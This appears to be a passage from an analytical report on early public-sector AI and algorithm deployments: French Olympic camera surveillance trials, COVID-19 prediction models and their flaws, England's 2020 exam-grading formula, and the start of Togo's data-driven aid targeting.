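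These alerts did little harm. Over the 20 days that RATP ran the software, its operators dealt with about a hundred alerts a day, mostly by looking at a screen, whereas a wrong match in Cardiff could get somebody stopped in the street. The best defence of the French trial is that, although the software was often unready, an operator could discard its mistakes before they affected anyone.

Detecting intrusions was also the most useful task on the railway. Over the whole trial, SNCF counted 660 true intrusion alerts and 233 false ones, a precision of 74%. One alert led operators to a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who, SNCF said, had been climbing under the front of a train. Police arrested the person further on. SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this does not fit its other figures, because it would mean more true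 intrusion alerts at the Games alone than SNCF counted in the entire trial.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. SNCF received 270 alerts for them during the Olympics, of which 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of the errors, and reflections, puddles and lighting caused another 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the other 21 relevant, or 8% of all alerts. The software also flagged people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as objects. The committee warned that this could lead to homeless people being targeted if anyone misused the system.

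The software has trouble detecting abandoned bags partly because it is banned from identifying people. It cannot distinguish a bag's owner from a stranger, so it can miss an abandoned bag when a passer-by stops next to it. It also cannot detect an owner standing just outside the picture. Software that recognised clothing might do better, and some users want it, but it would also make people easier to follow from camera to camera. The law gave up some accuracy to protect privacy, which seems reasonable while a human checks every alert.

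Fire and fall detection failed outright. The software raised fire alerts for vehicle lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset. In Cannes it once flagged the pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police dropped fall detection after calibration because it confused people with objects of similar size. Wintics admitted that its product was weak at detecting falls and said this was known when the contract was signed. The interior ministry had made the task optional for bidders but thought it worth testing anyway.

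That is a fair reason for a trial, provided nobody relies on the result. Nobody relied on fire and fall detection for long. Weapons detection, which only Cannes tested, had mixed results. At the festival, it flagged outstretched arms and people scratching their noses but missed guns that police officers were carrying. By the Christmas market, it was detecting soldiers' weapons, but it also flagged many pushchairs and bag straps.

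The sample is too small to judge how well the software detects crowd movements. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics, and SNCF recorded only two crowd movements in its trials. High thresholds also improve the statistics for overcrowding, where SNCF's 100% precision during the Games is based on five alerts.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns what the software missed. To measure this, someone has to watch the same footage or stage events, as the Cardiff evaluators did with volunteers, and check whether the software raises an alert. The committee in Paris wanted staff to leave bags, simulate fires and walk into forbidden areas, but users ran such tests only occasionally or not at all. At the committee's request, the police checked one day's footage from Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris. They confirmed that the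 software had detected both patrols that entered the zone, which is a good result but a very small sample.

### Too many police for the software to matter

The software led to very few interventions. The Comité d'évaluation attributes one intervention by the Paris police to it and seven by SNCF (six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object). RATP claims 62 "operational interventions", but the committee says operators passed these 62 cases to the security control room for a further check, and staff went to look in a few of them.

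The police report better results for the Paralympics, when the software made 431 detections, 45 of them false. They say 55 were useful and led the control room to act. The committee counts only one police intervention on the ground, so most of these actions were presumably smaller. The police have no statistics for the Olympics themselves because they decided that their officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

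During the Games, Paris had many people whose job was to notice trouble. *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, a review for the Senate's law committee (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), records that the Games employed 27,500 private security guards in addition to police officers and soldiers. At one stadium, the police pointed a camera with the software at a side entrance that was closed to spectators, where officers were already checking everyone. If a dangerous crush had begun at a station exit, staff would have been there to notice it.

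Commanders also had good reason not to rely on the software. The Paris police told the committee that one does not replace working methods known to be sound for an event on this scale, and one officer called the software "perhaps the future, not the present". The Games had justified the law, but they were also when users needed the software least and had the least time to learn it. The police had trained fewer than ten video operators by the Olympics because preparing for the Games took priority.

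Algorithmic video surveillance was most useful where there were too few staff to watch an area constantly but enough to reach it quickly. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police used it on the far bank of the river, a large area without permanent patrols, and sent officers on bicycles or a drone to check alerts. Branches, animals and insects still caused false alarms. SNCF applied the same reasoning to its stations, leaving out those near the Stade de France, which had plenty of staff, and those where nobody could have arrived in time to act on an alert.

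Users conclude that the software would do more on an ordinary day, and SNCF says it would "very certainly" have handled many more situations in normal times. This is plausible, particularly for detecting people on railway tracks at night, when few staff are about. But the trial did not test it, because the law restricted the software to special events. Having few staff could also limit the software's usefulness, since people still have to watch for alerts and respond to them.

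The people who used the software mostly liked it. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, and RATP's staff were enthusiastic. False alerts fell from two-thirds of SNCF's total during calibration before the Games to a little over 40% in live use. Because the algorithms did not learn during use, the committee attributes the improvement to better settings, more practised operators and closer contact with the suppliers. This supports the users' complaint that a trial made up of two-day events was a poor way to test the software.

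### Were civil liberties respected?

The committee found no breach of the Constitution, of EU law or of the 2023 law. Users kept to the permitted events, places and tasks, and held back when they were unsure. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables three nights running. Before they knew the cause, the police considered using the software to detect anyone approaching the site. They decided that the law might not allow it, and the paperwork would have taken too long. Somebody identified the animal by watching the ordinary footage instead.

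CNIL carried out six inspections while the software was running at the Games and three more afterwards. It told Dumont and de La Gontrie that users had broadly kept to the tasks the law allowed, though it had not yet closed its files.

The procedure failed once, just as the Olympics began. The Paris police prefect signed the authorisation for the start of the Games on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony, but published it only five days later. The police blamed an internal error during a very busy period. Until it was published, the public could not read the order and challenge it in court, although the Constitutional Council had accepted the law partly because people could go to a judge.

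Information for the public was also poor. The posters were often too small to notice, and during the Olympics only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the trial. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% approved of software that detects risks without recognising anyone, and 76% approved of software that recognises people. When asked for their top public safety priority, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose AI cameras.

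La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, and the Human Rights League dispute the committee's conclusion. They argue that the software does process biometric data, because it analyses the outline of a body or the way a person walks. The committee answered that, "at this stage", the data do not allow anyone to single out an individual, and the legal definition covers only data that do. The committee has the better case on this narrow legal point. But the associations mainly feared that the trial would get people used to the technology and that lawmakers would then extend it, and the finding that users obeyed the 2024 rules does not address that fear. The committee said that whether to extend it was a political choice outside its remit.

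### The end date

Some members of parliament proposed general use of the software before the trial began. In September 2024, four months before the evaluation was ready, the Paris police prefect, Laurent Nuñez, told a parliamentary committee that he was personally "very favourable" to a renewal and would push for one. His force used the software, and he held one of the users' seats on the evaluation committee.

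In February 2025, senators Dumont and de La Gontrie made the most careful case for an extension. They considered the results too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. The trials had been short, the police presence exceptional and the choice of products narrow, but every user wanted to continue. The senators therefore proposed extending the experiment, with better training, better public information and more freedom for users to choose and adjust the software. They also suggested considering the software's use beyond special events.

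This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but almost any result could have supported the same argument. The software's users asked for more time because it added little, and they would have asked to keep it if it had performed very well. The 2023 law set an end date and required a report, but it did not set a result that the software had to achieve, such as a minimum precision or a number of incidents that staff would otherwise have missed. Opponents and supporters could therefore cite the same eight clear interventions by the Paris police and SNCF, either as a reason to stop or as a reason to test for longer.

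Parliament tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a bill on public transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck the amendment down on 24 April 2025. The Council found no link, even an indirect one, between the amendment and the original bill, according to a submission by La Quadrature du Net (2025) on a later law. The Constitution requires such a link to stop lawmakers from adding unrelated measures to a bill. The Council ruled on procedure and did not decide whether an extension was justified.

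The permission had already expired on 31 March, so the sunset clause did take effect. Police and transport companies then had no legal basis for running the software live in public places until at least the autumn, when deputies were working on the next attempt to renew the permission, a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Article 35 of the bill revived the experiment until 2027.

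The government's delegation for the 2024 Games had already told the evaluation committee that winter sports might need the software because mountain venues cover huge unfenced areas, much like the far bank at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software had been most useful. A deputy told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that people kept reassuring her about the schedule for 2030, but that in 2024 time had run short for algorithmic surveillance in particular. If calibration was too short in 2024, that is one reason to start early.

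However, the permission ends in 2027, so it cannot be used to secure the 2030 Winter Games. It could only serve as preparation, and in the meantime users could run the software at concerts and football matches across the country. La Quadrature du Net called the Winter Games a pretext. An Assemblée nationale report on the bill also cautioned that the security lessons of 2024 did not fully apply to 2030.

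The latest renewal is not tied to any Games. By 2026 Nuñez was interior minister, and that summer Parliament adopted his public order law, known as RIPOST. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), a record of the debate on the bill, gives the relevant article's title as the extension and widening of the experiment. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes the final version from an opponent's point of view. Article 50 extends the experiment until 2030. It also expands the areas covered to include the surroundings of buildings and other places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The Constitutional Council upheld almost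 all of the law in its decision 2026-915 DC.

Supporters can say that the wider scope answers the main criticism of the Olympic trial. If the software added little because the streets were full of police, then running it for months in a place with normal staffing would show whether it is worth having. RATP has a practical reason to want this, since the number of abandoned objects on its network more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, and each one can stop trains.

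Opponents reply that a surveillance measure that the authorities can renew every three months at a permanent site is an experiment only in name. In an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, they argued that a tool presented as exceptional for the Olympics was becoming lasting, and they tried to bar its use at political and trade union demonstrations. The sequence of laws supports their argument. Each renewal set a new end date, and the last one removed the condition limiting the software to special events, which is close to what the ratchet theory predicts. The original bargain also banned facial recognition, and neither the committee nor the senators proposed lifting that ban for live use.

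A longer trial will be more useful than the first only if someone measures its results. In September 2026, the interior ministry had not yet issued the list of places, and La Quadrature du Net was asking which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would return.

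## AI for diagnosing and triaging COVID-19 patients

The French police had 14 months between the law on camera software and the opening of the Olympics, but hospitals had no such time to prepare before COVID-19 reached them in early 2020. Many places were short of laboratory tests, intensive care units were filling up, and doctors could not reliably tell which patients would get worse. AI researchers offered two kinds of model. Diagnostic models used a chest X-ray or a CT scan (a more detailed type of X-ray image) to estimate whether a patient had the disease. Prognostic models used information such as age, blood tests and breathing rate to estimate who would need intensive care or die.

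Hospitals needed help identifying COVID-19 patients. Unberath, Ghobadi and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Clinical Decision Support for COVID-19*, pointed out that a hospital that overlooks an infected patient puts other patients and staff at risk, while one that isolates too many people uses up protective equipment and delays other care. Building a model was quick because standard image-recognition networks were free and anyone could download chest images, but finding out whether the model worked took much longer. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a model in about five hours on graphics cards sold for computer games.

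### Hundreds of models, few of them sound

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) give the largest count in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a "living" review they updated in the medical journal BMJ from April 2020 to July 2022. For the last update, they screened 126,978 titles and kept 412 studies, which described 731 new models or tests of existing ones. They rated each for *risk of bias*, meaning flaws in a study that make a model seem to perform better than it would with new patients.

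Of the 731 models, 125 were diagnostic, and 75 of those used medical images. The group left diagnostic models out of its last assessment because laboratory tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. The test shortage that made AI diagnosis attractive had lasted only months, which left little time to evaluate a model properly before most hospitals stopped needing it.

The other 606 models were prognostic. The group rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 at low risk. The most common fault, in two-thirds of cases, was too few patients. The typical new model was built from the records of 414 people, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict, such as death or deterioration. Software that can combine dozens of measurements will usually find some combination that fits 74 cases by chance but fails on new patients.

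Researchers usually evaluate such models by the *AUROC*, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* cites a CT-scan score that was tested on only 27 patients and had a reported AUROC of 0.90, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 0.93. A sample that small would give a margin several times as wide.

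Even the studies at low risk of bias suggest that early results overstated the models' performance. New models had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.93 in the papers that introduced them, while existing models scored between 0.56 and 0.78 when other researchers tested them. The comparison is rough because these outside tests all came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre. About four in ten of the new prognostic models were nevertheless available in a form that doctors could use immediately, such as a web calculator.

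Wynants and colleagues identified eight models that performed adequately in a sound study, but they wanted others to test even these further. One of the eight, the PRIEST score for emergency departments, uses age, sex, a standard set of vital signs and how active the patient normally is, so it is closer to a checklist than to what most people would call AI. Another review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias*, recommended only one score for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score, which is not among the eight.

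A team led by the University of Cambridge reviewed papers from January to October 2020 on COVID-19 models that read chest images, and published its results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. It found 320 relevant papers, but only 62 described their methods well enough for a detailed assessment. None of the models in those 62 papers was ready for clinical use, and 48 of the papers tested their models only on images from the same source as the training images.

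The university overstated this finding by announcing it as a verdict on more than 300 models. The reviewers rejected most of the papers because they didn't describe the work well enough for anyone to reproduce it, and a badly described model may still work. The reviewers acknowledged that they had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals for this reason. But a hospital choosing a tool in 2020 had no better information than the reviewers did, so it had no more reason to trust an undocumented model than an untested one.

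### How a model can pass its test without detecting the disease

Developers normally train a model on one set of images and test it on another. The test is informative only if the images in the second set are new to the model and resemble those it will be used on in hospitals. The rush of 2020 made both conditions harder to meet.

Many researchers took their images from public collections that anyone could contribute to. Others then merged these collections and released the result under a new name, sometimes without noticing that one collection already contained another. The Cambridge team called the results "Frankenstein datasets". A researcher who trained a model on one collection and tested it on another could be testing it on X-rays from its training, which a model can classify correctly because it has memorized them. One paper reported a test on supposedly independent data that included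 the model's training images.

The comparison group was often unsuitable as well. To learn to recognise COVID-19, a model also needs images of people without it. For these, 16 of the 62 papers used a well-known collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, commonly without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 images came from adults. Michael Roberts, the review's first author, said that all such a model "could usefully do was to tell the difference between children and adults". It would score very well on a test with the same mixture of images but be useless in an adult ward.

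This is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to coincide with the right answer in its training data. In a 2021 journal paper, DeGrave and colleagues investigated how it happens by copying the usual method of the time. They used 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, which volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and more than 112,000 X-rays of people without it from a single American hospital. Since every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with lungs.

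The model did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. To test other explanations for the drop, the researchers tried simpler models and counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, but the drop remained.

They then mapped which parts of each image had most influenced the result. Sometimes these were the lungs, but often they were the edges of the picture, the patient's shoulders or the small letters that radiographers add to mark left and right, which differ in style between hospitals. To check whether the letters mattered, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimates shifted far more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. The model had partly learned to recognise where an X-ray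 came from. Another group had shown how easy this is. Even with the lungs removed from the images, its software could identify which collection an image came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a model at a second hospital, the usual safeguard, can fail to reveal that it relies on clues other than signs of the disease. Software can reliably identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, and also whether the X-rays passed through the body from the front or the back, which often depends on whether the patient was too ill to stand. If men or very ill patients are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can perform well at both by using these clues. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their model's performance.

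DeGrave and colleagues showed that a high score from that kind of data, which was the evidence most developers had, was weak evidence that a model worked. They trained their own model much as the published ones had been trained, so their results do not prove that each of those models failed in the same way.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

A flawed paper does no direct harm if nobody uses its model. Unberath and colleagues wrote in mid-2020 that AI had played little part in treating patients during the first wave, apart from "pockets of examples". A few months later, *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19* (Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) reported that some hospitals had approved image-reading models for triage or to assist radiologists. Wynants and colleagues also came across models that hospitals used without any scientific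 publication, so no literature review could assess them.

The most widespread model, the Deterioration Index, was already on hospital computers before the pandemic. It comes from Epic Systems, an American company whose software many hospitals use to keep patient records. The index estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* reports its use in at least 100 American hospital systems, with a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic had trained it on patients with other illnesses. By late April 2020, dozens of American hospitals were using it for people with COVID-19, and many had not finished checking whether it worked for the new disease. *Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?*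 (Leslie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2021) describes hospitals "hurriedly repurposing" deterioration models in this way, but does not name a product.

The tests came later. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists three in COVID-19 patients, shown here with one in other patients for comparison.

| Patients | Number | Share who deteriorated | AUROC |
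|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, University of Michigan | 392 | 26% | 0.79 |
| COVID-19, University of Michigan | 607 | 21% | 0.80 |
| COVID-19, study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 500 | 25% | 0.63 |
| Other patients, University of Michigan | 21,740 | 4% | 0.80 |

In Michigan, the index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it ranked other patients. Both Michigan results come from one hospital system, however, and their samples may overlap. The third result is much worse. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, which reports the test on 607 hospital stays, also compared the index with the research team's own model, which scored 0.85 to the index's 0.80. The gap was wider for warnings at least a day ahead.

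A doctor cannot tell from an AUROC how to act on a particular score. In the smaller Michigan study, about three-quarters of the patients who reached a score of 69 later deteriorated, which is high precision compared with the camera systems in Cardiff. But only 39% of the patients who deteriorated reached that score. (Patel and colleagues also give a specificity of 80%, the share of stable patients who were correctly not flagged, but the other figures imply about 95%.) A hospital could reasonably have watched patients closely because they had high scores, but it would have been dangerous to stop watching patients because their scores were lower.

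Part of that precision came from the disease, because many patients on a COVID-19 ward in 2020 deteriorated. If the index had the same error rates on an ordinary ward, where about 4% of patients deteriorate, only about a quarter of its alerts at that score would be correct. A hospital therefore has to choose a separate threshold for each group of patients, and for a new disease nobody yet knows what that threshold should be.

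A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, examined more than five million predictions that a model also called the Deterioration Index made for 13,737 patients. The model performed acceptably when they judged each prediction separately, but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. A patient who stays for weeks contributes thousands of predictions to the first count but only one case to the second. The model also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

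It was premature for the hospitals to start using the index for COVID-19 patients in early 2020, because they had no adequate evidence for that use. It later did reasonably well in Michigan, but that was partly luck. Human review was also a weaker safeguard than at the Paris Olympics, because a doctor cannot tell by looking at a patient whether a forecast for the next day is wrong. Leslie and colleagues warned that some clinicians accept faulty advice and others dismiss good advice.

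The index also shows how AI could be both too slow and too hasty in the same year, because the checks fell most heavily on people who wanted to study whether a model worked. A university team with a new model needed an ethics board's approval to access patient records. A hospital that already had Epic's software could start using the index on a new group of patients without such approval, and the FDA had not reviewed the product beforehand.

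### How the FDA relaxed its rules

Companies that wanted the FDA's permission had two main ways to get it faster. The better known is the emergency use authorization, which the FDA can grant only after the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies such authorizations. The product must be for a serious or life-threatening condition with no adequate approved alternative available, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. The FDA needs only enough evidence to make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". Normally, a novel device needs a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective, and most medical software must be substantially equivalent to something already on the market.

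"May be effective" is a minimum standard, and the FDA can ask for more, as it did with the vaccines. A few AI products came through this route. In 2020 the agency authorized the Israeli company CLEW Medical's CLEWICU, which predicts respiratory failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients, and COViage, a product with a similar purpose from the American company Dascena. In 2021 it authorized an armband from Tiger Tech that uses machine learning to screen people without symptoms. The FDA at least reviewed the evidence for these products and could withdraw its authorization.

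In April 2020, the FDA issued a temporary enforcement policy for imaging. It would not object if manufacturers skipped the usual new application when they modified imaging systems and image-analysis software it had already cleared, provided the change created no undue risk. In practice, manufacturers judged that risk themselves. This made sense for a portable X-ray machine that a hospital wanted to move to another ward, but it was riskier for software, because a model that relies on shortcuts can look excellent to its developers.

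The federal public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and the FDA gave manufacturers another 180 days to apply for ordinary clearance or stop distributing products that depended on the enforcement policy. The policy outlasted the shortage of tests by about three years. Emergency authorizations depend on a separate declaration, so they did not lapse when the public health emergency ended. CLEW had already made the intended move from temporary permission to ordinary clearance, which it obtained for its software in early 2021.

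### "Ethics with urgency" and the cost of waiting

In 2020 Asaf Tzachor and colleagues called for "ethics with urgency", meaning ethical review that could keep up with the rapid use of AI. They accepted that AI could save lives in a pandemic and that the pressure to use it quickly raised serious ethical problems. An overloaded ethics board could take several weeks to reach a decision, and that year the boards gave priority to trials of treatments. Unberath and colleagues proposed three partial remedies: ethics sub-committees that deal only with AI projects, standard templates for study plans, and routes that a hospital approves before an emergency.

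Unberath and colleagues argued that ethics boards had slowed research, noting that papers on image-reading models surged only in late April 2020, about four months after the outbreak began. That is weak evidence against the boards, because nobody could have trained a good model in January, when there were hardly any patients to learn from. Unberath and colleagues acknowledge that data are always scarce early in an epidemic. Many of the papers that appeared quickly used public images, and those papers were often bad.

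Still, if a tool would help doctors find the patients who are about to collapse, delaying its approval means that some people die, and nobody counts those deaths. Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a bad tool than for delaying a good one, so they have a reason to be too cautious even in an emergency.

How much the argument from lost lives justifies depends on how likely the tool is to work and how long it takes to find out. Judging by the reviewers' ratings, a typical model in 2020 was unlikely to work. A tool like Epic's could also be tested quickly. A hospital can let the software calculate scores without showing them to doctors, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The smaller Michigan study used 392 patients, and a large hospital in a badly affected city could admit that many within weeks. Several hospitals could have pooled their cases and had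 an answer sooner. The argument is therefore a much better reason to test quickly than to skip testing. It is strongest where patients would otherwise get no assessment at all, for example in a clinic with neither laboratory tests nor a radiologist.

Leslie and colleagues add that a rushed tool is unlikely to harm all groups equally. Data came mostly from well-equipped hospitals, which tend to serve richer areas, while poorer people and ethnic minorities were more likely to fall seriously ill. The paper also gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin. Skin tone can affect its readings, and a model has almost no way to correct for this if the records omit skin tone. Several of the better prognostic models, including PRIEST, use oxygen readings. These are good reasons to check results for each group separately, though Leslie and colleagues did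 not measure how much harm any COVID-19 model did.

### What had changed by 2026

Hospitals now have far more evidence about the software they already own. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of Epic's Deterioration Index covering 542,983 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic reports. Epic's sepsis model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, averaged only 0.65 in outside tests, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported. Results also varied within a single organisation, with the Deterioration Index scoring from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven group. Patel and colleagues therefore want each hospital to test such a tool on its own patients before using it, a step that many skipped in 2020.

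American rules have moved in the same direction. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health record software have had to tell hospitals how they developed and tested the predictive models they supply, including whether anyone tested the models on outside data. But in December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

The FDA can also approve some changes to AI software in advance. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application, and then make those changes without applying again. This could help with a problem that Wynants and colleagues describe, in which new variants, vaccines and treatments make a model's risk estimates too high or too low even if it still ranks patients correctly. The manufacturer could agree with the FDA beforehand on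 how it will readjust the estimates and what test the new version must pass. Such a plan would probably not cover using the software for an entirely new disease, so in the first weeks of another pandemic a hospital would again have to decide whether to use a model built for other patients.

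## Algorithms that set exam grades and distributed aid in the pandemic

In 2020, two governments built systems for people whose lives the lockdowns had disrupted. In England, a formula set grades for pupils who could not sit their exams, and the government dropped it four days after the first results came out. In Togo, software selected poor villagers to receive emergency cash. Researchers who evaluated the software concluded that it worked better than the other methods the government was considering.

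Ofqual, England's exam regulator, chose a fixed statistical formula rather than machine learning, and the calculations could have been done by hand in a spreadsheet. The case is still relevant to the early use of AI because Ofqual had the same problem as many AI developers. It had to predict something about individuals from other people's records, it had never done this before, and the results were due in August. The formula is also simple enough that its errors can be traced exactly, which is rarely true of a machine-learning model.

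### How Ofqual calculated a grade

On 18 March 2020, the education secretary cancelled that summer's GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit. Ministers wanted the national spread of grades to be similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the grading method in full.

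Teachers predicted the grade each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. The predictions were generous, and would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had pictured their pupils on a good day. Ofqual therefore ignored the predicted grades in all but small classes. It kept the rankings because research suggests that teachers compare pupils more accurately than they predict grades.

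The school's past results determined how many pupils could get each grade. For A levels, Ofqual took the school's results in the subject over three years and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than earlier ones:

predicted share = past share + r × (q − p)

Here q is the share of this year's pupils who would reach a given grade if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results, p is the same estimate for the school's earlier pupils, and r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results were on file. The exam boards then went down the teachers' ranking and gave out each grade in turn until it ran out.

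Suppose that a school has entered 60 pupils for biology in the past three years and none of them got an A*. This year it has 20. Maya is the best of them, her GCSE results put her in the top tenth of the country, and her teacher expects an A*. The other 19 resemble the school's earlier pupils. In Ofqual's worked example, 36% of pupils with GCSE results like Maya's get an A*, so she adds about 0.36 to the number of A*s the class should expect, or 1.8% of 20 pupils:

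predicted share of A* = 0% + 1 × 1.8% = 1.8%

That is about a third of a pupil, which rounds down to zero, so Maya gets an A. If a tenth of earlier pupils at the school had got an A*, about two pupils in the class would get one, including the top-ranked pupil. Maya could now get an A* only in the last step, when the exam boards could shift the grade boundaries to keep the national totals on target.

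Ofqual tested the formula by using it to predict the 2019 A-level results. When it left out schools with fewer than ten pupils in a subject, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But a pupil can lose a university place over an error of one grade. The test also could not show how the system would perform with the teachers' rankings it would actually use, because there were no comparable rankings for 2019 and Ofqual had to assume that the rankings were correct.

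Ofqual replied that ordinary exam grades are also imprecise, because two examiners can mark the same work differently, and that its formula gave the right grade about as often as normal marking does. It also found no evidence that the formula was biased against any social or ethnic group. Both points are fair, but they concern averages. A formula can give a school roughly the right number of A*s every year and still give the wrong grade to a pupil who is unlike those before her.

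### The exemption for small classes

No formula can reliably predict grades for a class of three, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were low. It measured size by the harmonic mean of that year's entry and the total for earlier years, an average that stays low if either number is low. Ofqual used only the teachers' grades when this mean was below 5, only the formula when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. For example, a class of 6 at a school with 20 pupils in earlier years has a harmonic mean of about 9, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 58%.

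Pupils in small classes gained because teachers had been generous, as Ofqual had expected. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided that this would punish those pupils for other teachers' optimism. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share getting an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in mathematics, the most popular subject.

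The exemption probably favoured fee-paying schools, which tend to have small classes. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, to 48.6%. At sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups, it rose by 0.3 points, to 20.8%. Comprehensive schools' share rose by 2 points, but from a much lower base than that of fee-paying schools, so the relative increase was about a tenth at both.

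### The confidentiality dispute and the reversal

A-level results came out on 13 August. Ofqual's figures show that 39.1% of the 718,276 grades were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. About 281,000 grades were lowered, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more. The teachers' grades were so far above the usual national level that any method of keeping results near that level would have lowered a great many, so Ofqual's choice of method mainly affected which pupils lost out.

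The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, wrote to Ofqual in April to warn of the difficulties and proposed two of its fellows as advisers, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Ashby and Witherspoon, writing for the Society to the statistics regulator on 14 August, accepted that advisers should keep school data and internal discussions private. But they read the agreement as stopping the fellows from commenting on the final model for years (five, according to Civil Service World), and said that Ofqual never officially answered their questions about it.

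In a letter of 21 August, Ofqual (2020) said this account was wrong about both the agreement and the correspondence. Its chair, Roger Taylor, said Ofqual had not prevented experts from commenting and called its approach "normal and entirely ethical", according to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) replied three days later, though they acknowledged that such a system was hard to design at short notice.

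Two more advisers might not have changed much, since Ofqual understood the weaknesses of its formula fairly well. Timing was the more serious failure. Ofqual published the detailed method only on results day (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), so outsiders could not work through a case like Maya's while there was still time to change the rules. Ofqual had the rankings from early June and could have used those two months to look for pupils with outstanding GCSE results whom the formula had marked down, and asked someone to check their cases by hand.

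Pupils marched from Downing Street to the Department for Education. On 17 August, the authorities gave way and awarded each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. GCSE results were not yet out, so the formula never lowered those grades. The reversal came late for A levels, because universities had already begun to allocate places.

Restoring the teachers' grades also had drawbacks. At least 37.7% of A-level entries got an A or better, compared with about 25% in 2019. Pupils with cautious teachers were at a disadvantage to pupils with generous ones, which was the unfairness Ofqual had set out to prevent. In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation was concerned that the affair had damaged public confidence in statistical models. Its head said that debate about algorithms "veers between blind optimism in their potential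 and complete rejection".

### How Togo used satellites and phone records

Togo's cash programme, Novissi, began in April 2020 without machine learning. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) describes how a small government team built a working platform in ten days. About four million attempts to register crashed it on the first day. The government had no income register, so it used the voter register, which listed occupations, to find taxi drivers, hairdressers and other informal workers in areas under lockdown. Workers applied by dialling a short code on any mobile phone and received the money through the phone.

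That autumn, Togo's government wanted to distribute money from the charity GiveDirectly to the rural poor. It was enough for about 57,000 of the roughly 580,000 people in the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest districts), according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues explain how they helped choose the recipients in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

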